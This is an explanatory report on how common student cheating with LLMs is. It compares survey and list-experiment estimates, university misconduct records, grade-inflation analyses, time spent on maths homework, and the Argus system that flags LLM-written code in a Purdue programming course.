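It is much easier to show that an agent can finish a course than to find out how many students let one do it. The New York Times report describes some American students handing over entire online courses to agents but gives no rate. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found little evidence on how common agents that take actions are in any field. The available data suggest that chatbots remain far more popular. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, reports that weekly use rose sharply in the first half of 2026 but remained well below that of ChatGPT. Codex users are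 not typical students, so this is only a rough guide to student use. Watkins also considered ChatGPT the main AI tool students use to study and cheat.

### What software engineering students handed over

The evidence is better on which assignments students hand over to LLMs and why. In *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026), de Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues surveyed 116 undergraduates in more than 20 countries, the largest group in South Africa. They asked them to describe a time they had used an LLM against a course's rules or expectations, and then to tick the types of coursework where they had done so.

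| Type of coursework | Students who had used an LLM in ways likely not permitted |
|---|---|
| Programming assignments or labs | 71% |
| Regular classwork or weekly exercises | 46% |
| Software design or documentation | 41% |
| Essays or written reflections | 34% |
| Group or final-year projects | 33% |
| Quizzes or short online tests | 29% |
| Major exams | 15% |

These figures show where students who misuse LLMs tend to do it. They don't show how common cheating is, because the researchers accepted only students who had used LLMs in coursework, recruited mainly through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, and the opening question assumed that the respondent had broken a rule. The ranking partly reflects the degree, since a history student has no programming labs, and partly how often each task comes up. The researchers also threw out answers that looked AI-generated.

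Some students delegated a whole assignment and others only part of one. One student who was stuck close to a deadline asked an LLM for a full solution, edited the code and submitted it. Another usually used an LLM for help with homework but once copied the answers completely. In group projects, one student had a model write most of the code because nobody else in the group was working, and another pasted the group's program into a model in the final week to find the errors.

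When the researchers asked what had made this use easier or more tempting, 78% chose heavy workload or overlapping deadlines and 60% chose remote or online assignments. Fewer chose limited checking by teachers (37%), unclear rules (34%), the belief that nobody would detect it (34%) or what their peers were doing (30%). Many students also cited stress or a lack of time in their own words. With weekly exercises, they often just wanted to finish routine work faster. Overwork is the most respectable excuse on the list, so the 78% may be somewhat inflated, but students also told the MIT committee that they were most tempted when they feared missing a deadline.

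Time pressure seems to have mattered more than vague rules. Only 23% of the students said that the course had set out its expectations clearly and explicitly, yet just a third blamed unclear rules. Afterwards, 36% felt indifferent and 21% felt guilty, but 85% expected the practice to weaken their skills. One third-year student wrote of being unable to do what a third-year student should. Many of these students apparently knew they would learn less but went ahead to meet the deadline.

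### Answer sites and essay mills

A student under pressure used to have two paid options, a homework-answer site and a ghostwriter. Shares in Chegg, one of the answer sites, lost almost half their value in one day in May 2023, after its chief executive told investors that ChatGPT was hurting growth in new customers. In October 2025 Chegg announced that it would cut about 45% of its staff, and blamed AI and a fall in visitors from Google. Chegg's decline doesn't measure cheating, since honest students used the site too and Google's own AI answers took some of its visitors, but it suggests that many students will no longer pay for a worked solution that a chatbot gives them for free.

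The effect on essay mills is harder to judge, because they publish no accounts. Their prices look hard to sustain, since even a cheap 1,500-word essay costs more than a month of Einstein's cheapest plan. But a mill can now use AI to produce an essay at almost no cost and still charge the old price. The University of Sydney has reported that some providers already use AI. A customer who pays for human writing cannot easily check whether a person wrote it.

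New sellers that never employed human writers have also appeared. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, Watkins came across Moonbeam, an app built on OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. Its developer later marketed it to students as a way to cheat. After Watkins complained to OpenAI and criticised the developer in public, the developer dropped the student offer and later sold the app. Einstein followed the same pattern on a larger scale, and Hitchcock called it the most thorough "automated contract cheating engine" so far. Because services like these have a seller, someone might be prosecuted under laws against essay mills. In both cases, though, the effective pressure came from complaints and lawyers' letters, and the underlying models stayed on sale.

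## What students admit in surveys

Nobody watches students do coursework at home, so most estimates of how many cheat with LLMs come from asking them. The estimates range from 3% to 95%, largely because surveys measure three different things: any use of AI, use on assessed work, and use that breaks a rule. A history student who asks a chatbot what a rotten borough was has used AI, and if the answer goes into an essay, the student has used AI on assessed work. Whether that breaks a rule depends on the course, and in most courses it probably wouldn't. Headlines often present one of these figures as if it were another.

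### Any use

The highest figure comes from an annual student survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, report that 95% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates had used AI in at least one way that academic year, up from 66% two years earlier. The question covered jobs and hobbies as well as study, and the list of uses included Google Translate and automatic YouTube captions.

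Other surveys found fewer users. In a YouGov poll of 1,027 UK students in June and July 2025, 66% said they used AI for their degree (Times Higher Education, *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’*, 2025). A survey of more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities by Edinburgh Napier University researchers found that 32% did not use AI in their studies at all (Times Higher Education, *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*, 2026). In the United States, Contractor and Reyes's *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that over 80% of students at one selective college used AI academically within two years of ChatGPT's release.

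Part of the difference must come from differences in the questions. A student who ticks "automatic captions" on a long list might well answer no when asked whether they use AI for their degree. The Edinburgh Napier researchers also describe "conscientious objectors" who avoid AI on principle, and they may be more eager than most to fill in a questionnaire about it.

### Use on assessed work

HEPI also asks students how they have used generative AI to prepare assessed work. Freeman (2025), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, reported that the share who had done so rose from 53% to 88% in a year, and Stephenson and Armstrong found 94% in December 2025. Most of this use is of kinds that few universities would punish, so the 94% is not a cheating rate. The survey covered both what students had done and what they considered acceptable.

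| Use of generative AI for assessed work | Had ever done it | Considered it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Having it explain concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Getting ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring their thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text and editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Including generated text directly | 12% | 15% |

The last row is the closest to cheating, and it grew from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. It may include students who broke no rule, since some courses now ask students to use AI in their assignments. More students thought the practice acceptable than had tried it. A student could also be counted for using one generated paragraph in three years.

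YouGov asked a narrower question and found that 15% of students had used AI to create material for graded work, which is the source of the "one in seven" in news reports. According to Times Higher Education, 13% of all students had generated sections of a piece, 8% had generated a whole piece and then edited it, and 3% had handed in a wholly generated piece unedited. The article also gives this last figure as 5%, which is the share among AI users. YouGov polled only domestic students, but the Edinburgh Napier researchers found that international students relied on AI the most.

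Between 41% and 58% of the students who had generated graded work in one of these ways also called it unacceptable. By a rough calculation, 6% to 9% of all students had therefore used AI in a way they thought was wrong.

### Use that breaks a rule

The largest study of cheating with AI appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley, with Smirnov and Kizilcec, analysed answers from more than 95,000 students at 20 US public research universities. They estimated that at least 9% had used AI to cheat. Their estimates were 7% for monthly users and 26% for daily users.

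The data are older than the publication date suggests. Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the university, reports that the survey ran in spring 2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. Chirikov said it already felt like something "from a past life". Kapoor also reports that the 9% is a share of the students who had used AI. About two-thirds had, so the share of all students would be nearer 6%. The news agency dpa left out that the figure covers only AI users, and its story in The Star, *'Very serious': Researchers sound alarm over AI misuse at university*, says that one in ten students use chatbots to cheat.

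The difference between monthly and daily users is hard to interpret. Frequent use may lead students to cheat, or students inclined to cheat may use AI more, and Chirikov doesn't claim to know which. Daily users also have about thirty times as many chances to break a rule as monthly users, so more of them would be expected to have done so at least once even if they were just as honest. Across subjects, heavier use did not go with more reported cheating. Around 60% of computing students used AI at least monthly, compared with about a quarter of arts students, yet students in science and technology subjects were less likely to report cheating with it.

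#### How a list experiment works

Students who have cheated have good reasons to deny it, so Chirikov and colleagues asked indirectly, using an established method called the list experiment. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A researcher splits students at random into two groups. Students in one group read four harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses" and "I plan to take a summer course", and report only how many are true of them. Their average is 1.80. The other group reads the same four statements plus "I used AI to cheat on an assessment", and averages 1.89. Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should be true about equally often in both, so the extra 0.09 comes from the added statement. Each student who cheated adds one to their own count, so an average increase of 0.09 means that 9% of students cheated. A student who answers "2" doesn't reveal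 whether they cheated, because nobody can tell which two statements they meant.

In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) asked students at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023 how many statements on a list were true of them, but not which ones. The 457 students given four statements averaged 1.821, and the 467 also given a statement about cheating with ChatGPT averaged 2.058, so an estimated 23.7% had cheated. When the researchers then asked the first group directly, 9.6% said they had. Students were much franker about their intentions, with both methods finding that about 22% planned to cheat with ChatGPT.

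Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, ran a list experiment with UK undergraduates in August 2024. When asked directly, 8.9% said they had cheated with AI in the past 12 months, while the list experiment produced an estimate of 21.9%.

#### What can go wrong

The list method protects students but makes the estimate much less precise. Most of the variation in the counts comes from things like who wears glasses, which makes the share who cheated hard to estimate. Newton's direct figure has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, compared with 6.5 for the list estimate, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 35%. The bottom of that range is close to the direct figure.

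Estimates for subgroups are even less reliable. Nguyen and Goto put cheating at about 33% among women in the later years of their degrees and 43 points lower among women in the first two years, which implies that minus 10% of the newer students had cheated. Most of this noise disappears with a sample close to 95,000, which is the main reason to give the *Science* figures more weight.

If all the harmless statements are true of a student who has cheated, the maximum answer reveals the cheating. Researchers try to choose statements so that few people agree with all of them or with none. Newton, who used six harmless statements, also merged the answers 0 and 7 into one option and counted everyone who chose it as 0. Some students who cheated will still leave the sensitive statement out of their count. The word "cheat" could also change how students answer the harmless statements, though Nguyen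 and Goto tested for this and found no sign of it.

Students also misread the task. Newton's pilot included a check where only the fifth statement on the list was true, and many students answered "5" instead of "1". Careless answers can raise the estimate. If a tenth of the students in the invented example picked a number at random, their answers would average 2 in the group with four statements and 2.5 in the group with five, and the estimate would rise from 9% to about 13%. Newton rejected respondents who failed two attention checks, and the merged option also removes this bias.

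A list experiment also can't show what students mean by cheating. Newton didn't define the word. Although 85% of the students said they knew their university's rules on AI, 9.4% of those asked directly said they had used it but didn't know whether that was cheating. A dyslexic student who had AI turn their own notes into a first draft, then rewrote it, called this cheating "by technicality". Another student had ChatGPT write an essay plan and said it was not cheating. Of the 179 students who described what they had done, more described planning (44) than having AI write the main content (29), and many of these students had said they hadn't cheated or weren't sure. Chirikov considers the *Science* figures conservative partly because students could report only use they recognised as against the rules.

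The British and Vietnamese estimates are more than double the American one. Chance, differences in question wording and differences in who took part could each explain some of the gap. Newton recruited through the paid survey site Prolific and had too few students aged 20 or under. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) put indirect estimates at 20 to 34% of college students, and point out that these don't show whether someone cheated once or repeatedly. The evidence supports an estimate that roughly 6 to 25% of students knowingly cheated with an LLM at least once in the first two academic years after ChatGPT, but it doesn't support a much narrower range.

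#### Newer surveys

Researchers have published little indirect evidence from the years since, so the recent figures depend on students answering openly. In the Edinburgh Napier study, 67% of AI users said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to, while 5.2% of habitual users said they used it despite such a ban "most of the time" or "always". That seems to leave more than a quarter of users in between, presumably including some who break the rule occasionally. Counting the students who don't use AI in their studies, nearly four in five respondents claimed, in effect, to respect a ban.

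For *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,003 US college students between June and September 2026, along with separate samples from Dartmouth College, where they work. They asked students about their own AI use and their peers'. Whitford (2026) reports the national results in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*.

| Use of AI | Do it themselves | Say their peers do it |
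|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising readings | 39% | 60% |
| Creating outlines | 35% | 50% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Solving problem sets without taking time to understand the answer | 11% | 49% |
| Pasting AI text into assignments with little editing or reflection | 8% | 50% |

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon sorted these uses by whether they help or harm learning, so not everyone in the bottom rows broke a rule. The researchers have little doubt that some students hide their own cheating, but suggest that students overestimate how often others cheat.

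The two figures in the bottom row could both be accurate. If 8% of students paste in AI text and each student knows the habits of eight classmates, about half of all students would know at least one who does it. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon accept that respondents may have reported the worst behaviour they had seen, but note that students' answers about themselves and their peers match well for other uses. This is a good objection, because if students had answered yes whenever they knew of a single classmate, nearly all of them would have said that their peers use AI to explain concepts, and only 58% did. But students may hear about a classmate who pasted in a whole essay and never hear about one who asked for an explanation of elasticity. The 50% is better read as a sign that students are familiar with cheating than as an estimate of how many cheat.

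According to Rismanchian and colleagues, two studies, by Lee and colleagues in 2024 and Chen and colleagues in 2026, found little or no change in how many high school students reported cheating compared with before ChatGPT. These totals may miss large changes in how students cheat and how much. A student who used to copy a friend's homework and now generates it counts as having cheated in both years. The total also stays the same if students who already cheated do so more often or hand over more of the work each time. Rismanchian and colleagues also suspect that students underreport cheating and disagree about what counts as misuse, and the researchers' own records of study time suggest a larger change.

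### What universities record

Universities also record the students they catch. The Guardian requested these figures from 155 UK universities under freedom of information law, and 131 supplied at least some data. *Revealed*, published in June 2025, reports almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Partial figures for 2024–25 indicated a rate of about 7.5.

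Newton's survey covered nearly the same period. When asked directly, 89 in every 1,000 students said they had cheated with AI, or about 17 for each recorded case. The list estimate would raise that to more than 40 for each recorded case. Newton left out first-year and postgraduate students, so the populations are not identical, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

A case of cheating enters the statistics only after a marker suspects it, decides it is worth the time, and persuades a panel. With generated text, the marker usually has no source to show the panel, and Newton cites research in which markers who suspected AI use weren't confident enough to begin an investigation. According to Wonkhe, besides declarations, UK universities increasingly rely on admissions and vivas (oral examinations on the student's own work). A university that holds many vivas will therefore record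 more cheating than one that holds few, even if their students cheat equally often.

University records are also uneven. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) found that suspected cases had increased up to fifteenfold at some leading universities, and raised questions about "patchy record-keeping" and inconsistent detection. Some universities have no separate category for AI. The University of East Anglia logged 1,473 confirmed breaches of its misconduct regulation between 2019–20 and 2024–25, but the regulation puts plagiarism, collusion and contract cheating in one category. UEA's *FOI_25-271 Academic misconduct by category and policies on Artificial Intelligence* explains that staff would have to read each file to find the cases involving AI. When such a university creates an AI category, its recorded rate rises from zero even if students'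 behaviour hasn't changed.

Proven plagiarism, by contrast, fell from 19 cases per 1,000 students to 15.2 in 2023–24, and The Guardian expected about 8.5 the following year. Plagiarism and AI cases together came to about 20 per 1,000 in 2023–24, so students seem to have been switching from copying text to generating it. The same calculation for 2024–25 gives only 16. Perhaps fewer students cheated that year, but it seems more likely that they were moving from an offence that universities can prove to one that they often can't.

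### When AI fills in the survey

A newer problem with surveys is that some respondents use LLMs to answer them. The survey that asked software engineering undergraduates where and why they had misused LLMs originally had 145 respondents. Two researchers read the written answers independently and agreed that 29 of them, a fifth, were probably AI-generated. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* that these answers looked suspicious because different respondents told nearly the same story in the same order, with the same polished phrasing and details that didn't quite fit. In three other surveys by the same team, the suspicious share ranged from 7% among professional developers to 31% among students.

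The researchers can't be sure that they removed the right people. An AI-text detector gave seven of the 29 rejected answers a 0% probability of being generated, and 68 of the accepted answers were too short for it to judge. All of these respondents came through Prolific and passed its screening and the team's attention checks.

Removing the 29 respondents hardly changed the tick-box results. The shares who felt indifferent or guilty about misusing an LLM changed by less than three percentage points. The share of Black respondents fell from 30% to 23%, which would matter in a study comparing ethnic groups. A survey with only tick-box questions gives researchers no prose to check, and browser agents can already complete such surveys unaided.

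The written answers changed more. Descriptions of generating code fell from 23 to 11, and the remaining accounts were more often about deadlines, confusion and material the student hadn't understood. The answers that de Souza Santos and colleagues threw out included several articulate reflections on academic integrity and the value of independent work.

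## What grades, study times and code histories show

Surveys depend on students answering honestly and on their idea of what counts as cheating, so researchers have also looked at grades, the time students spend on a problem and the saved versions of their programs. These records don't show which rule a student broke, if any. Researchers have to infer AI use from patterns in the records and then rule out other causes.

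### Grades

American grades were rising long before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. At Harvard, As made up 24% of all grades in 2005 and 60.2% twenty years later. If many students hand in generated work, grades should have risen after ChatGPT's release, but a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute part of the older trend to AI.

Chirikov (2026), who also led the *Science* survey, avoids this in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* by comparing courses with one another. The data come from a large public university in Texas, where state law requires universities to post their syllabi online. They cover the 319 courses that ran every autumn from 2018 to 2025 with more than 20 students, a total of 507,076 enrolments. Chirikov used an LLM to list the tasks, such as "write essay" or "read paper", in each course's autumn 2022 syllabus, which was published three months before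 ChatGPT was released. A course's exposure to AI is the share of these tasks that involve writing or coding, which averages 24%.

The method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. Suppose, hypothetically, that the share of A grades rises from 40% to 55% in a course made up entirely of writing, and from 40% to 42% in a course with no writing or coding. Changes that affected both courses, such as softer marking across the university, account for 2 points, and the other 13 are the estimated effect of exposure to AI. The estimate is right only if both courses would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT, which economists call the parallel trends assumption.

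Chirikov applies this logic to all 319 courses at once:

$$Y_{ct} = \alpha_c + \lambda_t + \beta\,(\mathrm{Post}_t \times \mathrm{Exposure}_c) + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

Here $Y_{ct}$ is the share of A grades in course $c$ in year $t$. The constant $\alpha_c$ for each course accounts for some courses being easier than others, and the constant $\lambda_t$ for each year accounts for anything that affected every course that year. $\mathrm{Post}_t$ is 0 up to 2022 and 1 from 2023, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Chirikov estimates $\beta$, the number of interest, at 0.13, or 13 percentage points, with a standard error of 3 points. Before 2022, grades in more and less exposed courses moved roughly in parallel.

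The 13 points are the predicted gap in the share of A grades between a course where every task is writing or coding and a course where none is. *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* (Times Higher Education, 2026) incorrectly describes them as the rise in A grades in "AI exposed" courses. Three-quarters of the courses had an exposure of 36% or less, and for a course with the average exposure, the same estimate implies about 3 points. When Chirikov compares courses that have any writing or coding with courses that have none, the difference is 4 points. That is still a considerable change over three years at a university where the average share of A grades rose only from 44% to 48%.

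The result applies mainly to writing, since fewer than 7% of the courses listed any coding task and the estimate for coding alone is too imprecise to be useful. Most of the extra As seem to have gone to students who would otherwise have got an A− or a B+, and the share of Ds and Fs hardly changed.

#### The homework comparison

Grades could rise without cheating if students learned more with AI's help or if stronger students moved into writing courses. In either case, grades should also rise in courses that rely on supervised exams. Chirikov therefore split the courses at the median share of the grade from take-home work, which was 30%, and estimated the effect of AI exposure separately in each half.

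In courses with less take-home work, exposure raised the share of As by 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In courses with more, it raised the share by a further 16 points, though the uncertainty is large, from about 4 points to 29. It is hard to see why better learning or better students would help so much more with homework than with exams. The estimates imply that the share of As would be about 9 points higher in a homework-heavy history course in which half the tasks are writing than in a homework-heavy course with no writing.

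Chirikov also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis with oral presentations, which LLMs are much less able to give for a student. If grades had also risen in courses with many presentations, something other than AI would probably be responsible. Chirikov found no significant effect and counts this in favour of the main result. However, the estimate is 6 points with a standard error of 9, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 24. That range includes the main estimate of 13 points, so the test could easily have missed an effect that large. Presentations are also an imperfect placebo because a chatbot can write the script for a talk.

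The homework comparison is much better evidence than the placebo. It shows that the increase was in unsupervised work, but this doesn't prove that students cheated. A student who has a chatbot criticise three drafts of an essay will hand in a better essay but may do no better in an exam. By 2025, 63% of the courses had an AI policy, and some presumably allowed that kind of help.

The weakest assumption is that nothing else changed after 2022 in the courses with a lot of writing and homework. Marking might have changed too, since a teacher who suspects that a third of the essays are AI-generated, but can't prove any of it, may stop distinguishing an A− from an A. This would also raise grades in just these courses, with AI as only an indirect cause. Chirikov told Times Higher Education that rising grades don't automatically mean something is wrong, and that flat grades don't mean an assessment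 is valid.

#### The Israeli study

Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd made a similar comparison in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, using records for about 36,000 students at a top Israeli university. They compared the same student's marks before and after ChatGPT in "AI-compatible" courses, where most of the grade comes from take-home exams and assignments, and in other courses. AI availability raised marks in the AI-compatible courses by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100. Weaker students gained the most, which narrowed the spread of grades. The spread also narrowed in Texas, but there the change was near the top of the grade range.

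Students returned to classrooms after the pandemic at about the time ChatGPT appeared, which makes changes in grades harder to interpret. Chirikov points out that courses with take-home work and courses with exams may have adjusted differently to the return. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) raises doubts about whether the strictest of the Israeli analyses support the conclusion of grade inflation. An effect of about one mark in a hundred could easily disappear under a different method, so the Texas study is the better evidence, though it also covers only one university.

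### Time spent on mathematics problems

Grades measure the finished work. Online homework systems also record how long a student spent on it, and a student who pastes a question into a chatbot and copies back the answer spends very little time.

Rismanchian and colleagues studied 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, a mathematics site that serves more than four million students a year. They measured how the time students spent on word problems changed relative to graph problems. Word problems consist entirely of text, so a student can copy one into a chatbot in seconds. Graph problems are much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

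Among college students, the relative time spent on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter after ChatGPT's release, compounding to 26.9% over eleven quarters. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, but did not detectably change in Grade 5 (around age ten). This pattern is roughly what we would expect if AI were responsible, because older students work more on their own and have easier access to chatbots. Time spent on graph problems stayed about the same.

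The 27% average fall could come from a minority of students pasting answers or from many students saving a little time on each problem, and the data can't show which. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the times, which makes the average sensitive to very short times. If a pasted answer takes a tenth of the usual time, pasting about one answer in seven would produce the whole fall, even if the other answers took as long as before.

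The parallel trends assumption is doubtful here, because college students were already getting slower on word problems relative to graph problems before ChatGPT, by about 0.7% a quarter. That trend is in the opposite direction to the later fall, so it can't explain it, and correcting for it raises the estimated fall to 35.8%. But the correction assumes that the earlier trend would have continued at the same rate. The researchers treat the learning times only as supporting evidence.

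#### With and without supervision

A student may also take less time for a good reason, such as having already learned from a chatbot how to set up equations. That student should be faster in a supervised test too. Rismanchian and colleagues could check this with the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student may take. Some students sit the test in a test centre under human supervision, and others sit it at home with nobody watching.

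The researchers analysed 12.2 million response times. In the unsupervised tests, students' time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. In the supervised tests, the estimated change was zero, with a margin of error of about 3% either way. This seems to be the study's most convincing result, because a general change in how students read or calculate, or a change in the questions, would have affected both groups. The colleges decide who gets supervision, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but to explain the result, that difference would have to start mattering in late 2022 and only for word problems.

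The unsupervised tests are also better evidence of cheating than the practice sessions. During practice, many students were probably free to ask a chatbot for help, and Rismanchian and colleagues say that not all the AI use in their data is cheating. The fall in practice time therefore reflects how students study and is a poor measure of misconduct. The comparison will also get harder to repeat, because browser agents and models that can read images are beginning to handle graph problems too.

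### Saved versions of student programs

A programming course can keep a more detailed record than a quiz site. At Purdue University in Indiana, students in a C programming course do their homework on a university server, which saves a copy of their program each time they test it. Students know the copies are saved. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches these copies for signs of LLM use. The copies come from six spring semesters, 2020 and 2022 through 2026, all taught by the same instructor with similar assignments.

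Argus looks for several things:

- features of C that the course has not taught and the assignment doesn't need, such as a speed optimisation that professional programmers use and that LLMs often copy from them;
- a style that doesn't follow the course's conventions, or stray comments that name an LLM;
- a very short time between the first saved copy and the final one, given the length of the assignment;
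- bursts, in which at least 30 new lines appear at a rate of 15 or more lines a minute, which looks more like pasting than typing.

Argus adds these features up into one score for each assignment. A feature counts for less if many students in the class use it, and for nothing if the task calls for it. The saved copies matter because a program that looked suspicious earlier may no longer look suspicious by the deadline. Staff treat a sharp drop from a high score just before submission as a further warning sign.

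#### What the staff did with the scores

Staff use the score only to choose whose work to review. In spring 2026 they reviewed the 300 students with the highest scores, and anyone in the top 150 on a single assignment. Three staff members examined each student's work independently, then met to agree on a decision, giving students the benefit of the doubt. Each reviewer spent about eight hours in total, with a median of 1.5 minutes per student. Reading the raw files without Argus took more than ten minutes per student.

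They flagged 267 of the 584 students who sat the first midterm exam, or 45.7%. Among the 150 highest scorers, they dropped only four cases. Each had an innocent explanation, such as a burst of lines copied from the assignment description, or advanced features that the student used consistently and had probably learned elsewhere.

The 45.7% is much higher than the 6 to 25% estimated from surveys for the first two years after ChatGPT, but it is a different measure. It covers a single course two years later, in the subject where LLMs are perhaps most useful, and counts anyone whom staff flagged for at least one of 13 assignments. A flag means that staff thought a case was worth pursuing, and no misconduct panel had confirmed it. On the other hand, students who used a model discreetly would have scored low, so staff would never have looked at their work.

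#### Would Argus have flagged honest students?

The best check for false positives is to run Argus on work from before ChatGPT. Racovan and colleagues did this for 2020 and 2022 and found very low scores. The last column of the table below gives the correlation between students' average Argus scores on homework and their exam marks. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher Argus scores always went with lower marks.

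| Spring semester | Average Argus score | Correlation with exam marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | +0.16 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | About zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | About zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

The old scores show that students didn't write code like this before LLMs, but they can't rule out that honest students do now. Someone who learns C in 2026 from model-written tutorials, or who picks up a chatbot's habits by asking it to explain pointers, may write code with the same features. The small positive correlation in 2020 suggests that a high score was then, if anything, a sign of an experienced programmer.

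The staff also based the indicators on current LLMs, which they tried on old assignments, weighting the features according to what the output looked like. Argus should therefore be best at spotting the models of 2026. Racovan and colleagues conclude from the low scores in 2023 and 2024 that LLM use had not yet become widespread in the course. Students may also have been using earlier models whose code looked different, in which case the jump since 2024 is partly due to Argus detecting more of the LLM use. The negative correlation in 2024, when the average score was still below 2, suggests that some students were already using LLMs then. The size of the jump is the least reliable part of the study, but the count for 2026 doesn't depend on it.

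#### Fewer matches between students

The staff also ran MOSS, a similarity checker that compares students' programs with one another. In spring 2026 it flagged about two or three suspicious cases per assignment, significantly fewer than in earlier years. As with the fall in proven plagiarism at British universities, the most likely reason is that students who used to copy now generate their work, and generated programs often don't match one another. The drop in MOSS cases is therefore weak evidence that students have become more honest.

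### Written answers and the students who deny using AI

Prose is harder to check than code because universities rarely have a record of how a student wrote it. In *Artificial Integrity* (2026), Rismanchian and a different group of colleagues avoided this problem by running a course themselves. They studied what they call "concerning AI usage", where a chatbot does most or all of the work and the student contributes little.

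A conference summary, *Measuring Students’ Use of AI in Short Answer Questions*, seems to describe an earlier stage of the same project. The researchers recruited undergraduates from three philosophy courses to take an online course on intellectual virtues, and didn't tell them until afterwards that the study was about AI. They collected 507 short answers from 79 students. Some answers contained signs that the student had pasted the question into a chatbot, and some carried hidden formatting from a chatbot's web page. From these two signs alone, the researchers identified 18 students (23%). Two people also independently judged whether a chatbot had written each answer in a 15% sample. Using both methods, the researchers found that 28 of 77 students (36%) had let a chatbot answer at least one question. They would probably have found more by reading the remaining answers.

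In the full study of 70 students, 41% to 70% used AI this way at least once, depending on which signs one counts. A fifth of the students relied heavily on chatbots for all their written assignments. The first version of the study had 81 students and the same 41% to 70% range.

More than half of the students who clearly used AI said that they hadn't, which is a serious problem for any survey that asks directly. This agrees quite well with the list experiments in Britain and Vietnam, where indirect estimates were about two and a half times as high as direct ones. Some of the students who denied using AI may have thought that their use didn't count, but this is harder to believe of a student who pasted in the question and copied out the answer.

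The setting weakens this evidence, because the students had volunteered for a research study and may have cared less about a short quiz on intellectual virtues than about an essay for their degree. The wide range, from 41% to 70%, also shows how much the estimate depends on judgement when there are no definite signs of AI use. The sample is too small to tell us much about students in general, and the study is better evidence that self-reports are unreliable than of how common AI use is.

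Students may use AI differently when they have permission. PsyPost's *How college students actually use ai for their writing assignments* describes a pilot programme in which instructors let students use AI text for up to half of a paper if they marked it in blue. Across 50 papers, 8.2% of the words were blue, and more than half of the students included no AI text word for word. Most first asked the AI for help with planning and sources, and asked it for prose only late in the conversation. The 8.2% figure depends on honest marking, but these students had less reason to hide their AI use than students under a ban.

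### Whether students learned less

In the Purdue course, students sat three supervised written exams without notes. Those whom staff had flagged averaged 61.9% and the others 73.5%. Averages fell as the number of flagged assignments rose, from 69.4% for students with one to 59.0% for those with five and 54.4% for those with eight or more. Students who dropped out after the first midterm in 2026 had higher Argus scores (19.5) than those who stayed (11.4).

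Racovan and colleagues take this to mean that students who rely on LLMs don't learn to program independently. That is plausible, but students who were already struggling would also be the most likely to use an LLM, and would do worse in the exams even if it did them no harm. The pattern by number of assignments fits this explanation equally well, since the weakest students would need help most often. An older finding that the researchers cite also suggests this. In 2017, before students had LLMs, Pierce and Zilles reported that those who plagiarised in a computer science course got lower grades. Separating the two explanations would require a measure of students' ability before the course.

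The exam gap is more useful as a check on Argus. If staff had mostly been flagging experienced programmers with unusual habits, the flagged students should have done better in the exams than the rest.

The ALEKS study avoids the problem of weaker students by comparing kinds of question instead of kinds of student. About one question in thirty on the placement test is an extra that the software assigns at random, regardless of how the student is doing. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed these questions in tests that students usually take after practising on the site. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25% over the eleven quarters.

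Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the 25% fall in supervised tests is a smaller change than it sounds. If students used to get 60% of the word problems right, the odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. The fall brings the odds to about 1.13, which means 53% right. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same students from 60% to about 74%, even though they turned out to know less when supervised.

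This is the most direct evidence of lost learning from ordinary study, but it is limited. It comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. To test the result, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" a thousand times. An effect at least as large appeared in 5.6% of the shuffles, or 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty.

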